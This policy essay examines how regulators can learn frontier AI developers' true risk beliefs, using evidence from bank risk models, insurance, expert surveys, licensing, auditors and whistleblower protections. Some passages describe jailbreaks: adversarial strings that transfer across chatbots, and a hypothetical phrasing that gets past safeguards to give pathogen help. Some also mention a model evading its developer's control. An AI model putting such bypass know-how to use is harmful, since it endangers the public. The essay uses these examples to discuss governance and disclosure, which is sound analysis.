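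In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) tested whether banks' risk estimates differ simply because some banks are more optimistic, as some AI developers may be. They used loans that several American and foreign banks had made jointly to compare up to 15 banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time, between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, reported lower probabilities of default. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted size, on which its capital requirement depends, by about a third.

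To separate optimism from self-interest, Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time. Banks' risk estimates fell when their capital did, whereas a consistently optimistic bank should give low estimates whether or not it is short of capital. The pattern was stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders knew less. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, as one would expect if the banks used better information to set prices than to report to the regulator. These results don't rule out honest disagreement, but it doesn't explain them well on its own.

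Bank regulators have also tried something like a scoring rule. A bank reports the "value at risk" for the shares, bonds and other assets it trades, which is a daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators count the breaches, or days on which actual losses are larger. A bank with four or fewer breaches in a year stays in a "green zone". A bank with five to nine enters a "yellow zone" and must hold more capital, and one with ten or more faces the largest increase.

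Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly records from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. An honest bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter (days when its trading losses exceed its own risk estimate), however risky its trades are. The banks averaged 0.54, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would have found nothing wrong. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during 2007–2009. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average. Banks shaded their estimates most when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate ones.

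The form of the penalty mattered too. Banks that had just entered the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks that had just avoided it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from another breach. A penalty imposed mostly at one threshold deters a firm strongly before it crosses that threshold, but less afterward. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size by the same amount no matter how many errors came before it.

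### Would AI developers do the same?

A developer has the same motive as the banks whenever its own risk estimate decides whether it can sell a product. The motive may be stronger for frontier developers, since a company can lose its lead if a release is delayed by a few months. Behn and colleagues found that banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, so an honest developer might lose business to a rival that shaded its estimates.

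Detecting shaded estimates would be much harder in AI. The banking researchers had data on thousands of borrowers, some of whom defaulted each year, and a profit or loss for every trading day. They could also compare two banks' risk estimates for the same firm. Each AI developer estimates the risk of its own models, in its own terms, and the events that matter most have never happened, so nobody could currently prove from outcomes that developers had shaded their estimates by 25 percent.

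Some of the researchers' methods might still work. Behn and colleagues compared what banks told the regulator with what they charged borrowers. An official could similarly compare the risk estimate a developer files with the one it gives its board or insurer, or with what it spends on guarding a model. She could also ask a second party to assess the same model, as METR did with Anthropic's claims about automated research, and track when the developer's estimates change. A developer whose estimates are always low may simply believe the risk is low, but estimates that drop just before a big launch, or when a rival pulls ahead, give more reason to suspect shading, as with a bank short of capital.

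Approving a developer's method in advance would not be enough. Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates were more biased where the banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. A frontier developer chooses nearly all of its inputs, including the tests, the thresholds and how much it assumes its safeguards reduce risk. Each choice might look defensible to an official, even if every one lowered the risk estimate.

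### When the estimate sets no requirement

The German banks' estimates were less biased when nothing depended on them. European insurance law uses a similar idea. Article 45 of the EU's Solvency II directive, reproduced in *Own risk and solvency assessment* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, requires each insurer to assess its risks and how much capital it needs to cover them, but the assessment "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". The insurer must demonstrate its methods, use the assessment in its strategic decisions, repeat it after any significant change in its risks, and report the results to its supervisor. It must also say how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind its official capital requirement.

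The consequences are weaker than in banking, but they don't disappear. A supervisor who dislikes what she reads can ask questions, and the directive lists separate grounds on which she can raise an insurer's capital requirement. An insurer therefore still has some reason to look safe, although it can't save a known sum by lowering a particular number.

The United States also requires large insurers to complete an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) at least once a year and send the state a summary. The requirement covers insurers with more than $500 million in annual premiums and groups with more than $1 billion, according to *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. According to the NAIC's *ORSA Guidance Manual* (2025), state law keeps the summary confidential because it is likely to contain proprietary and forward-looking information.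 A frontier developer's view of its next model would contain the same kind of information.

Insurers that gain little by lying in their own risk and solvency assessments may also have little reason to do them carefully. William Fry's *EIOPA Publishes Supervisory Assessment of the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* describes EIOPA's 2017 review of national supervisors' first experiences with these assessments. EIOPA found that most insurers had made good progress but relied too heavily on the standard formula and needed to understand how their own risks differed from it. It also wanted boards to be more involved and found problems with the stress tests. Because these findings come from early assessments and concern effort rather than honesty, they don't show whether insurers' private estimates are more accurate than banks' were.

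California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use resemble the insurers' assessments, since they don't automatically lead to a fee or delay. Just as insurers can rely on the standard formula, developers could all copy the same few paragraphs from the industry's best-known risk report. An official could discourage that by asking each company how it expects its experience to differ from its competitors', and why. Article 45 similarly requires insurers to compare themselves with the official assumptions. AI has no agreed formula, so a regulator would first have to provide a reference case, such as the average estimate from a panel of outside experts.

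### Surveys that reward honest answers

Outside experts could also provide the estimate itself. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the US government insure AI developers against disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Every developer that trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on the probability of various disasters, as estimated in a survey of experts. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be.

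The survey would include developers, who have reasons to shade their answers. To address this, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, so answers can be scored without waiting for a catastrophe to show who was right.

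This works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 20 percent or 60 percent of experts are privately worried about a model, and considers the two equally likely. A worried expert takes her own worry as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she gives it a 75 percent chance and expects half of all experts to be worried. A calm expert gives it only a one-in-three chance and expects a third to be worried. Each therefore expects their own opinion to be more common than the group will predict on average.

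For each answer, the serum takes the logarithm of its actual share divided by an average of the predicted shares (a geometric average). If everyone else is honest, the expected scores are:

| | Answers "worried" | Answers "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Calm expert | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so people have a reason to be honest about those too.

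A worried developer loses about 0.3 points by pretending to be calm. If the pretence lowered its fee by $10 million, the government would have to pay about $33 million a point to keep it honest. Trout suggests dramatically increasing the payments for this reason, or else ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. But each developer's answer would still affect its competitors' fees, so it could gain by exaggerating the danger instead.

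Trout would also ensure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts, because respondents gain from honesty only if they expect most others to be honest. He would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers modestly, and bar participants from surveying the experts just before the official survey. These precautions help, but independent experts usually haven't seen the developers' unpublished tests. The more the survey relies on independent experts, the less it uses the developers' private information, which is the main reason to include developers. Trout hopes that developers could reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets, but they can do that only if the survey gives their answers some weight.

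More seriously, Prelec's proof assumes that respondents share a prior and differ only in what they have seen. In the example, everyone starts with the same even odds about how many experts are worried. Suppose instead that a calm developer is certain that 60 percent are worried and doesn't treat its own view as evidence either way. It would expect to score 0.34 by answering "worried" and −0.34 by answering "calm", so it would do better by reporting a worry it doesn't feel. The method therefore works much better for differences in information than for the stubborn disagreement that Guerreiro and colleagues describe.

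Trout acknowledges that the serum needs more testing, but says existing studies agree with the theory. His fee would be useful even if the survey were imperfect, because it would depend mostly on outsiders' estimates rather than on what each developer says about itself. The fee is in effect an ex-ante tax, so very optimistic developers would still overvalue a risky test.

### What an insurer's price can reveal

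A private insurer has a reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money if it charges too little. It can also ask to see a developer's tests and refuse coverage if the developer's answers are poor. A premium might therefore combine the developer's evidence with the judgement of someone who doesn't profit from the release.

Insurers sometimes reduce harm and sometimes increase it. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers' inspections, policy conditions and individually priced premiums more than make up for this. He now works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

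He thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid failures that annoy their buyers, but they face less market pressure to prevent remote disasters, and founders tend to be overconfident about those. He also notes that insurers have underpriced risks to win business and have even encouraged clients to hide information. He therefore recommends that the law require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks but not routine ones. The mandate would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and would bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

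Competition among insurers would be especially problematic when nobody has data. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), insurers have no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet. Their prices would therefore rest largely on their prior beliefs, and a developer could buy from whichever insurer was least worried, much as the least worried developer decides whether a dangerous model reaches the public. A single insurer prevents this, but everyone then depends on its judgement. A mutual has the further advantage that its members pay for one another's disasters, so a worried developer would have a financial reason to look closely at a less worried one.

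*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that insurers have traditionally looked for, including losses that occur at random, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. The harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk have no upper limit. Nuclear power raises the same difficulty, and American law handles it by dividing the losses among several payers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

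The nuclear precedent is less encouraging as a way to find out what companies believe. According to Trout's 2024 paper, the government based its indemnity fees on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. An AI scheme that charged only by computing power would have the same weakness. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* points out that even an accurate premium only moves the cost of a disaster from one party to another. The premium reduces the danger only if someone also acts on the warning behind a price increase before the loss occurs.

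### Menus and bonds

If insurance is mandatory, a regulator can't learn from whether a developer would have bought it voluntarily. The regulator can recover some of that information by offering a choice. For example, a developer that wants to release a model could either pay $50 million and owe nothing more, or pay $10 million now and another $1 billion if a defined incident occurs within a year. The second option has a lower expected cost for a developer that puts the chance of an incident below 4 percent. Developer A, who started at 1 percent in the testing example, would choose it, while Developer B, who started at 20 percent, would pay the $50 million.

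The regulator now knows whether each developer puts the probability of an incident above or below 4 percent, without having asked for a number. A third option, $30 million now and $250 million after an incident, would divide the developers into those with estimates below about 2.7 percent, between 2.7 and 8 percent, and above 8 percent. A menu with an option for every probability is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. Companies may find a menu easier to understand, since their directors choose between contracts more often than they fill in probability surveys.

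If the regulator inspects everyone who picks the second option because their confidence worries her, developers will include the cost of inspection in their choice, and some who believe the risk is low will pay the $50 million to avoid it. She learns the most if she can promise not to use the answers against the developers who gave them, but that promise may be hard to make when public safety is at stake.

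A developer that can't pay $1 billion will also find the second option attractive because it would never pay the full amount. If it has only $200 million to lose, that option is cheaper as long as the chance of an incident is below 20 percent. To keep the developer from avoiding payment by going bankrupt, the regulator could require a bond, which is money that the developer deposits beforehand and forfeits if the incident occurs.

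Bonds introduce a different distortion, because tying up money is costly. If a developer has to borrow the $1 billion at a rate two percentage points above what the deposit earns, the second option costs an extra $20 million a year and makes sense only if the developer puts the chance of an incident below 2 percent. At a difference of five points, the developer would refuse it even if it thought an incident impossible. A company short of cash would therefore look worried about an incident even if it were confident of avoiding one. Large developers with plenty of cash would reveal their beliefs more clearly, but a bond they could afford would still not cover the worst harms.

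Neither device shows whether a developer is confident because of its test results or because of a low prior.

### Making unsafe developers stay away

The most recent proposal uses test results instead of beliefs about catastrophe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme in which a company pays a fee to enter the market and then picks a licence from a set the regulator offers. The licence ties the price the company may charge to its model's performance on a test. The regulator designs the licences so that a company whose model falls short can't expect to recover the fee, while every company whose model complies has at least one licence worth buying.

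Suppose a regulator wants only models that would pass a randomly drawn safety test more than 80 percent of the time. It charges a $10 million entry fee for a licence that lets a company earn $12.5 million if its model passes the test and nothing if it fails. A company whose model passes 95 percent of the time expects to earn about $11.9 million, so it enters. A company whose model passes 70 percent of the time expects to earn $8.75 million, so it stays out. The companies don't have to report anything, and the regulator doesn't have to see inside their models.

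The company has to know how its model will perform. If it expects the model to pass 90 percent of the time when the true rate is 70 percent, it will wrongly pay the fee and enter. This is less of a problem than optimism about catastrophes, because a company can run similar tests beforehand and correct its expectations. A very profitable product would be a bigger problem. Unless the licence caps what the company earns from the model, including any strategic benefit from being first, the company may enter however badly it expects the model to perform.

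Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if the set of unacceptable test results is closed and convex. Closed means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the 80 percent limit counts as failing. Convex means that any random mixture of two unacceptable models is also unacceptable. Convexity holds when the rule sets a single pass rate, but often fails when it sets several separate requirements.

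Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 60 percent of requests for help with weapons and more than 60 percent of requests for help with hacking. One model refuses 90 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 65 percent of each kind and pass, without having made either model safer. If the regulator tightens the rule to exclude such mixtures, it will also exclude some companies that really comply.

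This problem would probably arise with frontier AI, because safety frameworks tend to have several separate requirements, such as those covering biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Singh and colleagues tried their method on requirements about fairness and about models that rely on misleading patterns in data, where a test can measure the fault directly. A test for catastrophic risk can measure only something that might lead to a catastrophe, so the regulator would still have to decide which results make a model too dangerous to sell.

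## What can outside auditors, certificates and employees bring to light?

In certification, an authority sets a standard and an outside party checks the model or the company against it. The developer doesn't have to state how dangerous it thinks its model is, and its own view of acceptable risk doesn't affect the result. Two developers with opposing beliefs about AI risk could therefore both pass. But certification requires someone to choose the standard and a way to measure whether a model meets it.

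Measurement usually starts with an audit, which *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines as an independent examination of a company's financial statements, operations or compliance.

### A certified failure rate

Aviation regulators require that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar numerical limit for AI. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then tests the system on random samples from that range, and a statistical method gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched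 lens or an ageing sensor.

A certificate of this kind makes a precise claim, for instance that the system fails no more often than a stated rate on a stated kind of input, with 99 percent confidence. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and refute the claim if it is false. With a large enough sample, the developer's prior beliefs hardly affect the result.

The sample may have to be enormous, though. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much a sample's average is likely to differ from the true average. At 99 percent confidence, it requires about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point, 2.3 million for one in a thousand, and 2.3 billion billion for one in a billion. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for the brake, but they present the case as a proof of concept and don't certify a real system.

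Engineers can't derive the limit from the technology. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate, and they want the authority to announce it in advance after public deliberation. The right limit also depends on how widely people use the system and how much harm each failure does. At a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Society might tolerate that many rude replies but not that many working recipes for a pathogen.

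The proposal covers much less of what frontier AI might do. Its calculation assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve when its inputs vary slightly, but that assumption often fails for language models when the variation is a typing error. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, although the estimates were still very close to the truth in one exhaustive check. Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, and they exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the chosen range.

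The exclusion of attacks matters most for harms such as help with a weapon, where the user is trying to make the safeguards fail. If one prompt in a million gets past them, someone who sends a million random prompts has a 63 percent chance of getting past them at least once, and a skilled attacker needs far fewer prompts. A model may also evade its developer's control in a situation that nobody thought to test. For the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, an outsider therefore has to examine the company's tests, safeguards and records as well as sample its model's answers.

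### When the company picks its auditor

The best evidence on how auditors behave when their clients pay them comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential there must submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

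The system had sensible formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

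The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
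- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Plants also cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

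The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

A government would find this package harder to apply to frontier AI. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can competently test a frontier model. The engineers could also repeat an auditor's readings with the same instruments, typically within ten days. A second team could similarly repeat a recorded test on a stored copy of a model, but it would have no instrument for rechecking a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low".

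### Honest certifiers can be vague

A certifier that never lies may still reveal very little. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows this for a certifier that can choose both its fee and how much of its findings to publish.

Suppose the five developers have risk scores from 1 (safest) to 5, and each point of apparent safety is worth $1 million to a developer. Only the certifier can prove a score. If it publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging $1.5 million per developer. The developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 pay, so the certifier collects $4.5 million. Outsiders assume an average score of 4.5 for the other two.

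The certifier can earn more by testing every developer that pays and publishing only that the developer is certified. If all five pay, outsiders can't tell them apart and assume a score of 3 for each, while they would assume a 5 for any developer that refused. The certificate is therefore worth $2 million to each developer, including the most dangerous, and the certifier collects nearly $10 million. The developer with a score of 1 would prefer to have its exact score published, but no one offers that service.

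If some products do more harm than good, Lizzeri's certifier reveals a little more, namely whether a product is one of them. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because the safest developers then go to whichever certifier reveals the most. In Gujarat, competition had the opposite effect, and plants looked for lenient auditors. The outcomes differ because Gujarat's auditors could falsify results, which Lizzeri's model rules out. More AI auditors would therefore help only if somebody also checked their work.

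### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's yearly audits of large developers begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the law requires a profession that doesn't exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law.

Under Illinois Public Act 104-0538, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result. These rules help, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. The act also doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or repeat checks by a second party, so in these respects it is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. Unlike the old system, it doesn't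 limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor. However, a lead auditor must sign the report and the developer must publish a redacted copy, so a careless audit could embarrass the auditor.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention internal forecasts. But the auditor must check compliance with a section of the act that includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and compliance with that ban seems hard to check without comparing the company's public claims with its private estimates. A reluctant developer might reply that its framework and test records are enough. The act grants access to materials but doesn't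 mention interviews, so the auditor could easily miss a disagreement that staff never wrote down.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The statute's wording is narrower. It refers only to the section on frameworks and disclosures, and the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would examine incidents only indirectly, by checking whether the developer followed its own plan for identifying and responding to them.

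The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. That is more information than Lizzeri's bare certificate provides, though the overall verdict could well be the same for every company. The auditor also judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself, so a developer that is relaxed about risk passes if it keeps its modest promises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report, the act requires the developer to provide only a redacted version.

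California has chosen to certify auditors under SB 813, signed in September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. An organisation can charge the company it assesses market rates if, as in Illinois, the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The company must not control the organisation's conclusions.

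According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it. The enacted version leaves each organisation to propose its own benchmarks and methods. The state therefore decides which organisations are competent to judge a model, but not how safe the model has to be, and a developer can choose the organisation whose methods suit it. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company.

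Developers may buy assessments mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit that followed the identified standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rewards a company for having had an audit, and a company might want that protection whether or not it worries about AI risk.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, people working on an audit can't negotiate for or accept a job with the company they are auditing, and an auditor must refuse work if another interest would impair its objectivity. Auditors also can't retaliate against their employees for protected whistleblowing. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry. These rules address the obvious conflicts of interest, but like the Illinois act, they let the company choose its auditor.

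### Outsiders inside the company

In the voluntary accord of September 2026, six developers agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The accord relies even more on the companies, because it has no legal force and each company hires its own auditor. The company also decides how much the auditor sees, which could be every forecast it has made or only a set of policies. If only the board sees the auditor's report, the directors may learn a great deal about their staff's fears, but the public will learn only that an audit took place.

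The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could see much more. With an employee's access, they could read test logs before anyone summarised them, see how a risk estimate changes between drafts, and hear objections in meetings. This is probably the closest an outsider could come to observing what a company believes.

But ordinary employees don't see everything, since companies restrict sensitive projects and boards meet in private. The promise is also voluntary, so an evaluator that makes itself unwelcome could lose its access. Working so closely with the people under review is a risk too. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009, found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. A fixed term and pay from an outside source would help. So would a right to publish, because a finding can't change outsiders'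 estimates if the evaluator can't share it.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what this access can achieve. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It therefore relies on the companies for continued access, but not for fees.

Reviews like this can show whether a disagreement comes from different information or different priors, which an official couldn't tell from the two sides' conclusions alone. METR accepted Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research only because of later evidence, so much of their disagreement about it came from differences in information. In August, METR still disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold after seeing a private version of the report and other non-public data. That disagreement is more likely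 to come from different priors or different readings of what the threshold means.

The reviews aren't certification, because METR gives its own judgement instead of applying a fixed standard, and its staff have prior beliefs too. The reviews also reveal little about dissent inside Anthropic, whose employee surveys are mainly about how people use its models.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Internal forecasts and dissent |
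|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Forecasts arguably; no stated right to interview staff |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | As agreed with the developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Developer | No binding terms | Only if the developer agrees |
| Embedded evaluators | No law decides | Like an employee's | Probably visible in part |
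| METR's review of Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Private report and other non-public data | Little on dissent |

### What employees can report

Employees can disclose information that a company would rather keep from its auditor. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

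Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Illinois has copied these rules and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect other employees who report violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

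These rules protect some kinds of disagreement better than others. An employee has a strong claim to protection if she knows that the company has hidden an alarming test result, or that its own forecast contradicts its public statements, which may violate the ban on misleading statements. An employee who has seen the same evidence as her managers but thinks they are too relaxed about the risk has a weaker claim. Whether she has reasonable cause to see a "specific and substantial" danger depends partly on her prior beliefs about AI risk, and a court might share her employer's.

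Federal law offers narrower channels. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties, and its rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so an employee has to show that the company misled them, not just that it endangered the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers even where no law has been broken.

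The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act, whereas SB 53 doesn't include journalists in its list of recipients for protected reports.

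Protection for employees matters because contracts can silence them. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. SB 53 wouldn't clearly prohibit such a promise if the promise let safety staff go to the authorities, so a former employee could still be barred from warning the public.

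### How much one person's view reveals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Kevin Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*, reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. His refusal is strong evidence about his own beliefs, since few people would risk that much without being seriously worried. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's beliefs, since many of his colleagues presumably had access to similar information and stayed.

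The person who speaks out is also likely to be among the most worried. In the licence example, where the true expected harm is 15 and estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the highest of 500 employees' independent estimates would average about 30. The most worried employee may decide what the public hears about a company, just as the least worried developer decides whether a product reaches the public. An official should therefore treat a whistleblower's probability estimate with caution but take any documents very seriously, because the official can interpret a test result using her own prior beliefs.

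She would also want to know how many colleagues agree. Suppose either one person or 30 people on a safety team reject the company's risk rating, and fear keeps each dissenter's chance of reporting down to 5 percent. Exactly one report is then about seven times as likely with 30 dissenters as with one, so a single report should make her suspect many more dissenters. If good protection raised each dissenter's chance of reporting to 90 percent, a single report would almost certainly mean a single dissenter. Protection would also make silence more informative, because 30 dissenters would all stay quiet about 21 percent of the time if they were fearful, but almost never if they were well protected.

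## Who should be told, and in what form?

When an evaluator or an employee finds something alarming inside a company, somebody has to decide who else should know. A newspaper, a state office and a rival developer would each use the finding differently, and each could do some harm with it.

### What each audience can do

Suppose a developer finds that an odd way of phrasing a request gets past its model's safeguards about once in 200 tries, and that the model then gives real help with growing a pathogen. The developer raises its estimate of the chance of a serious incident within a year from 1 to 3 percent.

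The public can't protect itself by refusing to buy the model, but voters can demand rules, injured people can sue, and outside scientists can judge whether 3 percent is reasonable. But a full account would teach the trick to the people most likely to misuse it. Publishing the figure can also put a candid developer at a disadvantage, because a rival that never looked for the trick can still call its own risk "low", which sounds safer than 3 percent.

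A regulator can delay a release, order more tests, or ask every other developer to try the same phrasing on its own models. To do so, the regulator needs to know the exact phrasing, how often it worked and whether any customers have found it. But an office that stores such reports will attract thieves, and a developer that expects a high estimate to delay its release will be tempted to understate it, as banks did with their own estimates.

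The phrasing is most useful to other developers, because the same trick often works on several models. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of near-nonsense tuned on freely available models also broke the safeguards of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The 3 percent figure is less useful to rivals because it depends on the first company's safeguards and customers. Sharing it with them may also speed up a race.

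The risk estimate is usually the least dangerous thing in the file, since a figure like "3 percent" doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A forecast of when a model will reach a threshold is more commercially sensitive, because readers can infer from it roughly when the next product is coming.

### Different information for different recipients

In 2024 Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed sending some kinds of information only to governments and sharing others more widely. Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. Parts of the plan have since become law:

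| Information | Recipients in the 2024 proposal | Law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current and upcoming training runs | Governments only | EU providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches its computing threshold; no general American duty |
| Safety tests and dangerous capabilities | Governments, contributing developers, independent experts | Public summaries in California; a fuller report to the EU's AI Office |
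| Serious incidents | Same | Governments, for the kinds each law defines |
| Near misses | Same | Mostly nobody |
| Safeguards and internal controls | Same | Published frameworks, with redactions |

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

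None of the three state laws provides for sharing one developer's confidential reports with another. The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary exchange among its members, which do not include xAI or DeepSeek. The reciprocity rule prevents free-riding by excluding companies that don't contribute, but the Forum's membership suggests that it may also exclude the least worried developer, whose mistakes the others most need to correct. Compulsory reporting would remove this problem because every developer would contribute.

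Kolt and colleagues also say a government recipient needs secure storage, technical skill, the legal power to act, and independence. They suggest that findings about hacking might go to a cybersecurity agency and findings about pathogens to a biosecurity agency. California instead sends everything to its emergency services office, which is simpler for developers but requires that one office to understand all of it.

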